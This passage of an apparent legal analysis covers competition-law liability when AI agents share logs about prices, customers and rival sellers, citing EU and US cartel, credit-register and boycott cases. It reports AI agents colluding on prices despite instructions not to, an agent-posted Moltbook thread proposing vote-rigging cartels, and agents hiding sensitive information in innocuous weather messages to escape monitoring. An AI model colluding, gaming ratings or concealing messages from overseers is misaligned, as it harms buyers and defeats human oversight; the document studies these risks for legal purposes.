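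The presumption may suit agents better than people, because an agent that reads the whole log before each price change sees a rival's entry every time, whereas a manager can forget a rival's remark. But an agent can read an entry without acting on it, and most of the agents that Tran and Yu tested ignored price cuts.

A firm can rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the exchange, for example by telling the other participants that it does not want such information, or by reporting it to the authorities. Eturas (2016) applied these rules to software. A Lithuanian company that ran a booking system for travel agencies told them in a message that it would cap online discounts at 3 per cent. It then changed the system so that agencies had to take extra steps to offer more. The Court held that agencies that knew about the message and did not object could be liable. Neither the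 technical cap nor the sending of the message was enough by itself to prove that an agency knew. A court could infer knowledge from other evidence, but an agency could answer that it had never opened the message.

The Court also accepted other defence evidence, such as proof that an agency had regularly given discounts above the cap. Such evidence could help Shop D, which is a member of the log containing the complaint about it. If its agent keeps selling at $68 after reading the complaint, those prices are evidence in the shop's favour. If the agent stops discounting, Shop D may look like a participant in the scheme that targeted it.

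Shop C could also run two copies of its pricing agent, one with the entry and one without, and offer as evidence that both charge the same. No court appears to have ruled on such a test. An authority would at least want to know that the copies matched the agent as it was on the day in question.

### How an agent could distance its firm

An agent that finds a rival's discount in a shared log could refuse the information, delete it, reply to it or report it.

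Refusing information about prices works best before the pricing agent has read any. A shop would do better to announce in the log that it accepts no such information than to rely only on a filter that discards entries about prices before they reach its pricing agent. The filter would help to show that the shop did not use those entries, but the other shops would not know about it and might take the shop's silence for consent.

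Deleting the entry afterwards is the weakest response. The other shops still believe the reader has accepted the information, and the deletion may destroy evidence the shop needs for its defence. It may also come too late. If an agent reprices every ten minutes and its owner deletes the entry after eight hours, the agent has already made 48 price decisions with access to the entry.

Replying with an objection comes closest to what courts expect of people. In Eturas, an agency could not know who else had received the message, so the Court said that a clear objection to the system's administrator might be enough. The same reasoning could help a shop whose log hides its members' identities. But posting an automatic objection under every message takes no effort, and a court might doubt the objection if the agent kept using the entries. A careless reply can also make things worse. An agent that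 writes "We don't discuss discounts because we never give any" objects to the exchange but also reveals the shop's pricing policy to every rival.

Reporting the exchange to an authority is the clearest way out, and it can bring leniency. The CMA now offers leniency for exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm, and it pays informants up to £250,000. In the United States, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department has urged firms to request a leniency "marker", which holds their place in the queue, before they finish investigating, according to Morrison Foerster. An agent that alerted its owner within minutes would give that shop a head start over the other three. The owner would also then know about the exchange, so any later silence would be deliberate.

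The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) considers holding people responsible when they put no safeguards on how their agents communicate to be new but consistent with existing case law. It explicitly draws the comparison with public distancing.

### Whether a shop answers for its agent

According to the EU's note to the OECD, the European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that firms cannot avoid liability for illegal pricing by arguing that an algorithm set the prices. The algorithm remains under the firm's control "in the same way as an employee or consultant".

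EU law treats employees and consultants differently, however. An employee who fixes prices makes the employer liable even if the management knew nothing about it. For outside consultants, the leading case is VM Remonts (2016). Three Latvian companies had bid to supply food to schools. A subcontractor used one company's bid to work out the prices in the other two, and the first company said that it had not known. The Court of Justice held that a firm answers for an independent service provider in any of these situations:

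- The provider was in fact working under the firm's direction or control.
- The firm knew of the anti-competitive aims of its competitors and the provider, and meant to contribute to them.
- The firm could reasonably have foreseen the anti-competitive acts and was prepared to accept the risk.

Ignorance is no defence for Shop B's owner if the shop's agent counts as an employee, but it might be if the agent counts as an independent consultant. To argue that the agent is independent, the shop might cite a Commission definition quoted in *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) by France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence. The definition describes AI agents as operating autonomously, "meaning they are not directly controlled by a human". The argument would probably fail, because a sales assistant also works for hours without direct control, and Shop B chose the agent, wrote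 its instructions and can switch it off.

Even a court that accepted the argument would ask what the shop could have foreseen. The law firm Bristows notes that authorities increasingly focus on this question. McCormick and White (2026), in *The robots are coming*, see a risk of liability where a person tells an agent to deal autonomously with other agents and lets it make business decisions such as pricing. They quote the legal scholar Thomas Burri, who points out that nobody can fully foresee how a machine-learning system will behave. He is right about individual messages, but even a shop that cannot predict the wording of an entry can foresee that a profit-seeking agent with a private channel to its rivals might discuss prices. Published experiments in which agents did so, such as Anthropic's, make it harder for a shop to claim it did not know of the risk.

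The CMA takes a similar position in its March 2026 guidance. A business that can reasonably expect a pricing recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential information may be breaking the law, even if nobody has told it so. The CMA suggests testing how a pricing tool responds to different prompts and explicitly instructing tools based on language models not to collude. It accepts that systems could learn to coordinate by themselves, without any human intent, but does not say that this would be illegal.

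American courts also hold organisations responsible for people who act with their apparent authority. In Hydrolevel (1982), volunteers at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers used its name to suggest that a competitor's boiler safety device was dangerous. The Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law, although it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. But the volunteers were people who understood what they were doing. Hovenkamp writes that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that liability depends on what the people involved agreed to do. If courts follow him, American plaintiffs could struggle to build a case on a log that no person at any shop had read.

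### Liability through a third party

A firm can be liable for helping a cartel even if it sells nothing in the cartel's market. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of plastic additives and supplied them with sales data. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld the fines against it, rejecting the argument that Article 101 covers only firms active in the affected market. An intermediary is liable if it intends to contribute to the participants' common aims and either knows what they are doing or could reasonably foresee it and accepts the risk.

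Under American law, competitors (the spokes) that each make a separate deal with the same third party (the hub) are not in a price-fixing conspiracy with one another unless something also links them directly. Lawyers call this link the rim, and it can consist of what each competitor knows about the others. In Interstate Circuit (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent film distributors a letter demanding minimum ticket prices. The letter named all its recipients, so each distributor knew that its rivals had received the same demand. The Supreme Court accepted that the distributors had conspired, even without direct evidence that they had spoken to one another.

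In July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied hub-and-spoke law to pricing software in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*. Hotel guests alleged that competing casino-hotels in Atlantic City had given current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common platform, knowing that their rivals did the same. According to PYMNTS, the guests also alleged that the hotels followed the platform's recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. The court let the case proceed. MLex's *Atlantic City hotel operators must face US antitrust case, appeals court rules* (2026) reports that the court said there are rarely legitimate business reasons to give competitors access to such information.

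In August 2025 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a complaint about Las Vegas hotels in Gibson v. Cendyn. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) presents the Third Circuit's ruling as a break with that decision. The two rulings may conflict less than that suggests, because Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* calls the Third Circuit's ruling the first by an appeals court to squarely address what a hub-and-spoke complaint about algorithms must contain. According to Holland & Knight (2026), complaints tend to survive if competitors pooled non-public data and the software used the pool to recommend prices, and to fail otherwise. These rulings concern what plaintiffs must allege. In a criminal case, as Glad pointed out, prosecutors would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

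The headphone log connects competitors more visibly than the hotel software does. Each shop's agent can read what the others post, whereas a hotel that sends data to a platform may see only its own recommendation. The shops plainly agreed to share warnings about bad traders, but it is harder to show that they also agreed to stop discounting. A plaintiff would need more evidence, such as replies approving the complaint about Shop D or refusals to deal with that shop.

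### Operators, protocol authors and model suppliers

The parties behind an agent's message have different degrees of control over it. The table gives each party's likely legal position if the log helped keep headphones at $80. No court appears to have decided such a case.

| Party | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Shop that deploys the agent | Probably liable, even if no person there knew | Liable if a court attributes the agent's agreement to the shop |
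| Operator of the log | Liable if it meant to help and knew or could foresee what the shops were doing | Liable if it joined the scheme; the shops also need a link to one another |
| Author of an open protocol | Unlikely to be liable for general-purpose tools | Unlikely to be liable without an agreement with the shops |
| Supplier of a model that rivals share | At risk if it pools rivals' data or knowingly helps them align prices | At risk mainly if it pools rivals' non-public data |

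An operator's position can change while the log is running. A company that hosts the log and never reads it resembles a landlord who rents out a meeting room. If a customer then complains that sellers are using the tag "sold below list price" to discipline Shop D, and the company does nothing, it will have trouble from then on denying that it knew. An authority must still show that the company intended to contribute. If the company also ranked shops by how rarely they discounted, it would be doing much of what AC-Treuhand did.

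A registry on a public blockchain may have nobody in that role. The people who wrote ERC-8004 can foresee in general that someone will misuse a free-text tag, just as a telephone company can foresee that cartels will make calls. That is not enough to meet the test for intermediaries, which requires an intention to contribute and awareness or foresight of what particular participants are doing. An author who added a field called "keeps to list price" to a protocol for retailers would face a much greater risk of liability.

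Rivals will often share a model supplier. The Autorité de la concurrence found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. If all four headphone shops buy from these three companies, at least two must share a supplier. Lee's experiment suggests that a shared model could bring their prices closer together.

The OECD says that authorities distinguish between rivals that share pricing logic and rivals that share a pool of data. Either can support a hub-and-spoke case if the firms know, or should know, that they are relying on a common tool to reduce competition. Buying a popular model because it works well is not enough to support such a case. At the Washington conference that MLex covered, Daniel Graulich of the US Federal Trade Commission put tools in the "low-risk bucket" if they are not really based on competitors'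 data. A supplier's tool would no longer belong there if its agents remembered Shop D's private discounts and used them when advising Shop B. The CMA warns pricing services against using one client's confidential information in recommendations to a rival.

### California's law on common pricing algorithms

California amended its antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, in October 2025, effective January 2026. The amendment prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone to adopt the price or commercial term it recommends. A common pricing algorithm is any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. Plaintiffs now only have to allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and need not allege facts that tend to exclude independent action.

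Hovenkamp believes that the law would have changed the result in Gibson if the plaintiffs had sued under it. Whether he is right depends on what "coerces" means, because by his own account the Las Vegas hotels usually accepted the recommendations but did not have to. He also reports a case under the new law over software that recommends fuel prices using data from competing petrol stations and can change the prices on the pumps. That case may show how far the law reaches.

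The definition is wide enough that it might cover a reputation log. The entry about Shop D uses a competitor's data, and it could influence prices. If the other shops threatened to cut off Shop D's referrals until it returned to $80, a court might call that coercion. But an entry alone contains no recommendation, and whoever brought the case would still have to explain how a list of messages is a pricing method. The law also makes conspiracy easier to allege, but it must still be proved, so the law probably wouldn't cover four agents that only reacted to one another's public prices.

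### The Moltbook cartel thread

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Upvotes earn an agent "karma", and people are supposed to watch without posting. On 5 February a thread appeared titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels". Addleshaw Goddard, who found it before it apparently came down, quote its proposal that "a cartel of agents cross-upvoted strategically" and then used the karma to launch a digital token. The post predicted that five to ten cartels would dominate the agent economy within six months and invited readers to send a private message. It drew hundreds of comments, many about how to stop members from defecting, according to McCormick and White.

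Nobody has established publicly who wrote it. An agent posted it, but a person may have told the agent what to write. *When Agents Talk* (2026) says that each Moltbook agent follows configuration files in which a person sets its beliefs, personality and posting rules. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that posting followed human waking hours, which suggests that people were running most agents interactively. A person could also pose as an agent. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found that the site exposed the credentials needed to do so.

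Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents on the platform normally wake on a fixed schedule, often every four hours, and a person who prompts one disrupts that schedule. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. If the gaps average four hours and the standard deviation is one hour, the result is 0.25, which suggests a machine's schedule. A result above 1 suggests that a person is prompting the agent. Among 7,807 agents with enough posts, about 27 per cent looked autonomous and 37 per cent human-prompted, and the rest fell in between.

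Li then traced six viral phenomena to the accounts that started them. Three accounts had irregular timing, one was mixed and two had posted too little to classify. This evidence is too weak to support Li's conclusion that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", although none of the six clearly began with an autonomous agent. Nobody seems to have tested the cartel thread this way. Li also estimates that a human prompt loses half its influence with every 0.65 steps down a chain of replies, so about a third would remain after one step and an eighth after two. Some of the replies about cartels may therefore have been more autonomous than the post.

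If a person dictated the post, the law treats the agent as a messenger and the case is an ordinary one. If the agent wrote it unprompted, the owner's responsibility depends on whether they controlled the agent or could have foreseen the post. Either way, the post was only an invitation, and an invitation that nobody accepts is not an agreement under section 1 of the Sherman Act. It is also unclear whether the agents represented competing businesses, and karma is not a price. The plan was closer to rigging a rating system at the expense of everyone who relied on it.

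Both sets of lawyers classify the thread as collusion that algorithms learn by themselves, the category that troubles authorities most. The thread only partly fits this category, because the post openly asked other agents to cooperate. Addleshaw Goddard concede that this communication simplifies the legal issue. If Shop B's agent had posted "stay at $80" where the other shops' agents read it, any shop that stayed silent could have been presumed under EU law to have taken the message into account.

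### Whether the law has a gap

The dispute is about agents that coordinate without any person intending it or knowing about it. No one in the debate argues that firms may use software to run an ordinary cartel.

The case for relying on existing law is strong where agents gossip, because their messages are contacts and a concerted practice needs no promise. Under the presumption, an authority need not prove what went on inside the model. If agents are treated like employees, their owner can be liable without knowing what they did, and AC-Treuhand extends liability to those who help. Courts have also long inferred coordination from indirect evidence. Defenders of existing law also argue that a special rule could hold an agent to a stricter standard than a manager, who may lawfully follow a rival's price.

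The OECD makes the more modest claim that existing concepts can address "at least some" of the challenges. Another OECD text says that systems that reach anti-competitive outcomes by themselves require "a shift in how responsibility is attributed".

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that AI agents expose a gap in the law. The law tolerates tacit collusion because people find it difficult to sustain without talking, but the paper argues that agents do not have this difficulty. Telling the paper's agents not to collude did not stop them, so an investigator might find nothing wrong in an owner's prompt. The researchers could also steer agents towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not tell which from the agents' written reasoning. High prices are not proof of collusion either, since they can have innocent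 causes. The paper therefore proposes requiring firms to prove through behavioural tests, before an agent makes market decisions, that it will compete.

Critics object that a simple pricing game says little about real markets. According to the paper, some features of real markets make collusion easier, such as stable competitors and predictable seasons, while others make it harder, such as the larger and more varied groups of sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. The game could therefore overstate or understate how easily sellers collude. The argument about evidence is harder to answer, because it would hold even if only a few markets were affected.

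Much of the disagreement disappears once agents that message each other are separated from agents that only watch one another. The certification paper says that authorities could readily prosecute two chatbots that emailed each other about raising prices. The gap it describes concerns agents that only watch. A log leaves evidence, at least while people can read the messages. The CMA cites research in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather. If selling agents did this, logged notes about late parcels could pass on information about discounts without any investigator noticing.

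The remedies also differ. The law professor Eric Posner told the conference that MLex covered that courts have long hesitated to punish firms for following a rival's price, because they cannot sensibly order a seller to ignore public information. He doubts that traditional antitrust law can deal with independent algorithms that end up at collusive prices. His objection does not apply to the headphone log, because a court could order the shops to keep prices out of it and their agents could still see every public price.

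## When sellers' agents share records about customers

Like a lender, a shop that lets customers pay later can't tell in advance who will pay. Lenders, insurers and manufacturers pooled records about customers long before AI, and courts have mostly allowed it. Those court cases are the closest legal precedent for a log in which selling agents report on buyers.

### Why lenders and insurers pool customer histories

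Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $100. Half of its applicants are careful borrowers, 2 per cent of whom will default, and half are risky borrowers, 20 per cent of whom will default. If the lender can't tell them apart, it expects 11 per cent of its loans to fail. Assuming defaulters repay nothing and the lender has no other costs, it must ask every borrower to repay $112.36 (100/0.89) to break even. If payment histories let it tell the two groups apart, it could ask careful borrowers to repay $102.04 (100/0.98) and risky ones $125 (100/0.80).

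In *Asnef-Equifax v Ausbanc* (2006), a case about a Spanish credit register, the European Court of Justice reasoned that such registers can be allowed partly because lenders that cannot spot likely defaulters charge everyone for the risk.

Pooling also weakens a supplier's hold on its existing customers. A bank that has lent to a careful borrower for years knows that she repays. Other banks don't know this and would ask her for $112.36, so her own bank can charge $112 and still keep her. Once the other banks can see her history, they can ask for only $102.04. *Not-So-Big and Big Credit Data* (Ferretti, 2018) describes this as reducing individual lenders' information monopoly. The Court of Justice says that pooling also makes it easier for new lenders, which have no customer histories, to enter the market.

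Shared records also discourage borrowers from defaulting, much as gossip kept ALIGN's agents giving. This matters most for small debts, which may cost more to recover in court than they are worth. Ferretti cites the term "reputation collateral" for a good name that works like a pledged asset. Insurers benefit mainly by detecting fraud. If they compare claims, they can much more easily catch someone who claims for the same damaged car from two of them.

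Sharing records hurts some customers. The risky borrowers in the example pay $125 instead of $112.36, and in practice a lender might refuse them altogether. The Court of Justice accepted this harm because EU law considers the effect on consumers as a whole. The Court also suggested that registers can protect people from taking on too much debt. *Information Exchanges and the Consumer Interest* (2007), a short critique of the judgment, calls that argument "a little patronising" and says that preventing excessive debt is a job for legislators, not for competing banks.

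### Three exchanges that courts allowed

In the 1910s and 1920s, American builders bought cement under contracts for a specific job. The manufacturer had to supply all the cement the job needed at no more than the agreed price, but the builder could take less or none. A builder could sign contracts with several manufacturers for the same job and, if the market price rose, collect far more cement than the job required. To prevent this, a manufacturers' association made its members report every such contract and sent inspectors to building sites. In 1920 the association found 1,392 contracts that builders had padded by more than 3.5 million barrels in total. Manufacturers cancelled about 2 million of those barrels.

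The association also circulated monthly lists of customers whose accounts were at least two months overdue. The lists gave the amount owed and any explanation, such as a disputed debt, but never included comments on the customer. In Cement Manufacturers (1925), the U.S. Supreme Court found all of this lawful, with three justices dissenting. The government had not shown any understanding among members about who should get credit, and members were free to use the information or ignore it. The Court assumed that most sellers would refuse to deliver cement they did not owe, and saw nothing wrong with that.

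The Spanish register in Asnef-Equifax held more than bad debts. It also listed outstanding balances and guarantees, so it covered customers who had never missed a payment. Ausbanc, an association of bank customers, argued that it would lead banks to treat each applicant alike. The Court of Justice replied that a credit register is not a restriction of competition by object, and that it would not normally have restrictive effects either if it met three conditions:

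- The market is not highly concentrated. Where there are only a few lenders, the data might reveal their market positions and strategies to one another.
- The register does not disclose, directly or indirectly, which lender a borrower has dealt with.
- All lenders can use the register without discrimination, both in law and in practice.

A register that fails one of these conditions may still be lawful. A court must then look at its effects and, if it restricts competition, at whether the benefits justify the restriction. The Court of Justice also refused to infer from the existence of a register alone that lenders would jointly boycott certain borrowers. In its view, such a register reduces uncertainty about whether an applicant will repay, but not about how competitors will behave.

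If the four headphone shops make up their whole market and their agents sign their entries, a private log of customers who did not pay would fail all three conditions. Letting other sellers in and hiding who wrote each entry could fix two of the failures. But hiding the author makes false reports harder to spot, and fake identities already dominate some open registries. An operator could check that the author is a real seller with a real unpaid invoice, and then withhold the seller's name from the other shops.

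American law has been more permissive. Factory 2-U, a discount clothing chain with more than 200 stores, went bankrupt in 2004. Its suppliers relied on factors, firms that buy a supplier's unpaid invoices and take on the risk that the retailer will not pay. A supplier usually cannot sell to a retailer that its factor refuses to cover. The chain's bankruptcy trustee alleged that competing factors had discussed Factory 2-U in at least 27 telephone calls over 19 months, telling one another their current credit limits and whether they were refusing its orders.

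In *Burtch v. Milberg Factors, Inc.* (2011), the Third Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Greenaway, upheld the dismissal of a trustee's lawsuit. The trustee had argued that competitors may share a customer's payment history but not their plans for that customer. The court answered that the legal test is whether the competitors agreed on how to treat the customer, whatever period the information covers. It also declined to treat credit information like price information, because firms need credit information to protect themselves from customers who can't pay.

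The trustee's own account suggested that the factors had decided separately. In April 2003, for example, Wells Fargo was declining all of Factory 2-U's orders while two other factors were still extending some credit. An agreement among the factors on credit terms would have been illegal per se.

### Credit committees and a closed insurance pool

The Colombian notebook makers' credit committees also grew out of a legitimate interest in which customers pay their bills. The Juzgado Segundo Administrativo del Circuito de Bogotá (2021), an administrative court, quoted the participants' emails when it upheld a fine on the credit manager of Carvajal, one of the makers. A table prepared for a meeting in October 2013 listed customers with credit limits, balances and payment terms. Next to some customers' names, Carvajal's staff had asked how the customer was paying the other companies.

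So far this resembles the calls in Burtch. But in March 2014 an employee of Scribe, a rival maker, reported that the committee had discussed 32 shared customers, and that several of them paid Scribe late but paid its competitors on time. She had asked the others what they did differently. They told her that every season they had each customer sign an agreement that set the due date, the interest on late payments and the returns the seller would accept. Carvajal promised to send her its version. In an earlier exchange, Carvajal's credit manager had told Scribe that Carvajal gave discounts of 1 per cent for paying a month early and 0.25 per cent for paying a week early.

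The manager argued that the committees covered only a few customers and that each company made its own credit decisions. The court accepted that exchanging information is not anticompetitive in itself, but found this exchange anticompetitive because of its content. The information allowed the companies to prepare a coordinated response to customers, and competitors outside the committees had no access to it.

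Part of the court's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the American and European cases. It objected that the companies could single out late payers and limit their own risk, but the other courts considered that the purpose of sharing. The exchange of contract terms and discounts is a stronger ground, since it reveals how a competitor sells rather than whether a customer pays. The setting was also much worse than in Burtch. Colombia's competition authority found that Carvajal had fixed notebook prices with its rivals from 2001 to 2014, and both rivals had confessed.

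Insurance Ireland (2022) was instead about access to shared data. Irish motor insurers pooled claims data, which helped them detect fraud. According to the EU's note to the OECD, the participants had 98 per cent of the market, so an insurer without access would have been at a disadvantage. The European Commission closed the case by making commitments on access legally binding, without ruling that anyone had broken the law.

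A new shop can be worse off with such a pool than with no pool. Suppose that 1,000 customers buy headphones on account and 20 of them never pay. The established shops share a list of the 20 and refuse them credit, so all 20 go to a new shop that can't see the list. If the new shop also wins a tenth of the 980 customers who pay, it has 118 customers on account, and 17 per cent of them won't pay, compared with 2 per cent across the whole market.

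*Information Exchanges and the Consumer Interest* objects that requiring a pool to admit newcomers is market regulation, because the other two conditions in Asnef-Equifax are enough to show that the pool does not restrict competition. The arithmetic suggests that they are not enough, because a closed pool can hide the lenders' names and still burden the one firm that might have undercut its members.

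### What agents could record

Competitors are fairly safe legally when they share facts about a customer's past defaults, let other sellers use the same records, and decide separately how to treat the customer. They risk breaking competition law when they agree on the customer's terms or on whether to serve the customer at all. American courts look almost entirely at whether the sellers decided separately, while under EU law it also matters who can use the records.

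Agents can record far more than defaults, because they have a transcript of every conversation. A payment history helps a seller estimate what a customer will cost to serve, while a bargaining history helps it judge how much the customer can be made to pay, which doesn't help prevent fraud or bad debts. No court appears to have ruled on most of the records in the table, so the last column is an inference from the cases above.

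| What agents record | Legitimate use | Risk to customers | Likely legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-payment | Asking for payment in advance | A false or disputed debt follows the customer | Usually lawful if sellers decide separately |
| Returns | Catching people who send back used or swapped goods | Sellers penalise people for ordinary returns | Safer if limited to evidence of fraud |
| Complaints | Catching repeated false claims | People stop complaining for fear of losing service | Doubtful, except for proven fraud |
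| Bargaining style | Very little | Sellers stop offering discounts to people who would pay more | Risky |
| Highest price accepted | Very little | The same, and rivals learn one another's prices | Riskiest |

A shared record about customers can turn into a common sales policy, for example on returns. A shop may reasonably want to know that a buyer sent back a brick in place of the product. If the shared log instead counts every return, the shops may all begin refusing people who return things often, and may then find it natural to agree on a stricter policy for everyone. The Colombian authority found that the notebook makers had agreed not to take back single notebooks.

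The wording of a record also matters. If a shop writes "Did not pay an $80 invoice due on 4 March; says the parcel never arrived", the other shops can each judge the dispute, and one of them might still sell to this customer for payment in advance. A shop that writes "Do not serve" gives the others no facts to judge and invites them to join a refusal. The cement makers' lists gave facts, including the customer's side of the dispute.

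Even a factual entry may work like a blacklist if the agents reading it are too alike. The factors in Burtch read the same facts differently, so Factory 2-U could still get some credit. Four shops whose agents run on the same model might all refuse a customer within minutes of one entry. The identical opening prices in Lee's experiment suggest this is plausible. Under American law, identical refusals are not an agreement. But the customer still couldn't buy headphones on account from anyone, and an error in the entry would do them as much harm as a real boycott. Requiring a person to review refusals would help only if reviewers at different shops sometimes disagreed.

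### A buyer who always accepts the second offer

Suppose a small office has a buying agent that turns down every first offer and accepts every second one, however small the reduction. Headphones cost the shops $60 a pair and list at $80. From experience, Shop B's agent expects that 40 per cent of the buyers who refuse $80 would accept $79, and all of them would accept $70. A second offer of $79 would earn the shop an average of 0.4 × $19 = $7.60 a pair, while an offer of $70 would earn it $10. The agent therefore offers $70, and the office saves $10 a pair off the list price.

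Over several orders, Shop B's agent tries smaller reductions and notices that the office accepts them all. From then on it offers $79 and earns $19 a pair. The office can still buy from Shop C, whose agent has no record of its habit and offers $70. But if Shop B's agent posts "always accepts the second offer" in a shared log, Shop C's agent will offer $79 too. The office now pays $9 more per pair wherever it goes, or $180 a year if it buys 20 pairs.

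The shops have not agreed on anything, and each charges the price that earns it the most. American courts rely on sellers deciding separately to protect buyers, but that doesn't protect the office here. Open access doesn't either, because if more sellers could read the entry, the office would have fewer places to get $70. An American plaintiff would probably have to challenge the exchange itself under the rule of reason. In the EU, a lawyer could argue that the entry also reduces uncertainty about competitors, because Shop B can now predict that Shop C will ask for $79. The counterargument is that the entry describes a customer, as a credit record does.

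The same kind of record can lower the price if the buyer compares offers. Suppose the office's agent asks both shops for a second offer and takes the cheaper one. Without a shared record, both shops assume it is an ordinary buyer and offer $70. If they learn from a shared record that it compares offers, each has a reason to undercut the other. When both offer $70, each makes the sale half the time and earns $5 on average, but a shop that offers $69 while the other stays at $70 makes the sale every time and earns $9. If they bid in whole dollars, the price can fall to about $61.

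| Price the office pays | Its agent asks one shop | Its agent compares both shops |
|---|---|---|
| No shared record | $70 | $70 |
| Shared record, shops compete | $79 | About $61 |
| Shared record, shops agree not to undercut | $79 | $79 |

Shared records could also help a buyer who doesn't shop around. If Shop C sees that the office has been paying Shop B $79, it can contact the office and offer $75. A credit register similarly makes a careful borrower less dependent on her bank, because other lenders can see her record and offer her better terms.

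Sharing sharpens competition in this way only if rival shops use the record to make competing offers and the buyer's agent compares them. The shops also must not see one another's current offers, or they could match a rival's price cut before it won the sale. Even then, shops have little reason to tell one another which buyers are overpaying and open to a better offer, because those entries would start a price war. They do gain from sharing which buyers accept any offer, so a log that sellers write for themselves will probably contain more entries of that kind. An authority could check whether a log helps buyers by counting the entries of each kind.

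### Customers' rights over their records

Competition law leaves most of a customer's rights to other laws. In Asnef-Equifax, the European Court of Justice said concerns about sensitive personal data are a matter for data-protection law, and noted that Spanish borrowers could check their entries and have them corrected or deleted.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see data about them, to have errors corrected and, in some circumstances, to have data deleted. It also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A log operator that rates customers could therefore fall under the rule even though it is the shops' agents that refuse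 the customers.

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers see their files and dispute errors, and a business that refuses credit because of a report must tell the consumer. The act applies to organisations that regularly compile such reports for others. It might well cover the operator of a log of unpaid invoices, but it would not cover a shop that keeps records only of its own customers.

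These rights work best against false entries. If an agent wrongly records that a customer didn't pay, the customer can produce a receipt, provided someone tells him about the entry. Getting the entry deleted may be harder, because ERC-8004 keeps even withdrawn ratings.

The same rights offer much less protection against bargaining profiles. The entry about the office is accurate, so there is nothing to correct, and a $9 difference in price may not count as a significant effect. Ferretti warns that sellers could use personal data to charge more to people who are willing to pay more or slow to switch. Data-protection law covers people, not companies, so the office might have no rights over its profile. Agents widen this gap in protection because thousands of buyers may use the same software. If the log records that buying agents of a certain make always accept a second offer, it identifies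 no one, but everyone who uses that agent could pay $79.

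## When bad ratings become a boycott

Sellers' agents also rate other sellers, and a seller with a bad rating can lose trading partners it has never harmed. Gossip protects a market in this way. For example, the agents that Zhu and colleagues tested stopped giving to persistent defectors. But rivals can also use gossip to punish a seller for competing too hard. If they jointly refuse to deal with the seller, they are running a group boycott, and American courts treat some group boycotts as illegal per se.

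### The lumber dealers' list

In the early 1910s, some timber wholesalers in the eastern United States sold directly to builders as well as to retail lumberyards, which regarded the builders as their own customers. The retailers' trade associations, in seven states and the District of Columbia, began circulating a confidential "Official Report" that named these wholesalers. On the form, which is reproduced in a 1913 order of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York (*United States v. Eastern States Retail Lumber Dealers' Ass'n*), the associations asked members to report any direct sale at once, if possible with the railway car number, the customer's name and the place of delivery.

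The retailers said they took great care to keep the list accurate. A retailer complained in writing to the association's secretary, who checked the facts with the wholesaler and dropped trivial or unfounded complaints. The association's board then decided whether the wholesaler made a practice of selling direct. A listed wholesaler could get its name removed by convincing the secretary that it had stopped competing with the retailers.

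In Eastern States (1914), the US Supreme Court found the retailers' scheme unlawful, even though it accepted that they had not agreed to stop dealing with listed wholesalers and faced no penalty for continuing. The Court inferred a conspiracy from the circulation of the list. The retailers' lawyer had conceded that the list would tend to make its readers stop buying from those wholesalers, and that this was its object. A retailer acting alone could drop a wholesaler for any reason, but the same act "may become a public wrong when done by many acting in concert".

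The Court particularly objected that the list led retailers with no complaint of their own to avoid the wholesaler. Taken literally, that objection would apply to all gossip, because a warning is most useful to those who have not yet been harmed. Yet 11 years later, in Cement Manufacturers, the Court let competitors circulate lists of customers with overdue accounts. Like the earlier list, these shared other firms' grievances without requiring anyone to act.

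The two lists differ mainly in the conduct that got someone listed. A customer who doesn't pay one cement maker may not pay the next one either. A wholesaler that sold timber to a builder had harmed the complaining retailer only by competing for a customer, and could still be a good supplier to a retailer in another town.

Publishing the list would not have solved the retailers' problem, because the 1913 order barred them from jointly giving anyone, member or not, information about direct sales, whether through the "Official Report" or "any similar device". The headphone shops would have much the same problem if they jointly kept a list of discounters on a public blockchain.

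### Red cards for dress shops

The US Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) concerned a guild of women's clothing makers whose designs had neither patents nor copyright. Other manufacturers copied the designs and usually sold the copies for less. The guild's members called this "style piracy" and refused to supply shops that stocked the copies.

The guild wrote the names of uncooperative shops on red cards and those of cooperative shops on white cards, and sent both sets to its 176 member manufacturers. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the guild threatened to cut off their supplies. Few shops could do without the members, who in 1936 sold more than 60 per cent of American women's garments with a wholesale price of $10.75 or more.

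To enforce the boycott, the guild sent inspectors into shops, audited its members' books and fined members who supplied red-carded shops. It also ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a garment was really a copy. The US Supreme Court still ruled against the scheme, holding that even if copying designs were unlawful in every state, manufacturers could not respond by jointly suppressing the trade in copies. The guild also argued that it had not fixed prices, but the Court replied that competitors can break the law by excluding others even if they don't fix prices.

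The guild's rules also went well beyond copying, regulating the discounts members could allow and barring them from selling to traders who worked from home. Once a group can punish one kind of conduct, it can easily start punishing another. Selling agents that already check one another's conduct might need only one more line in a prompt to do so.

### An expulsion without a hearing

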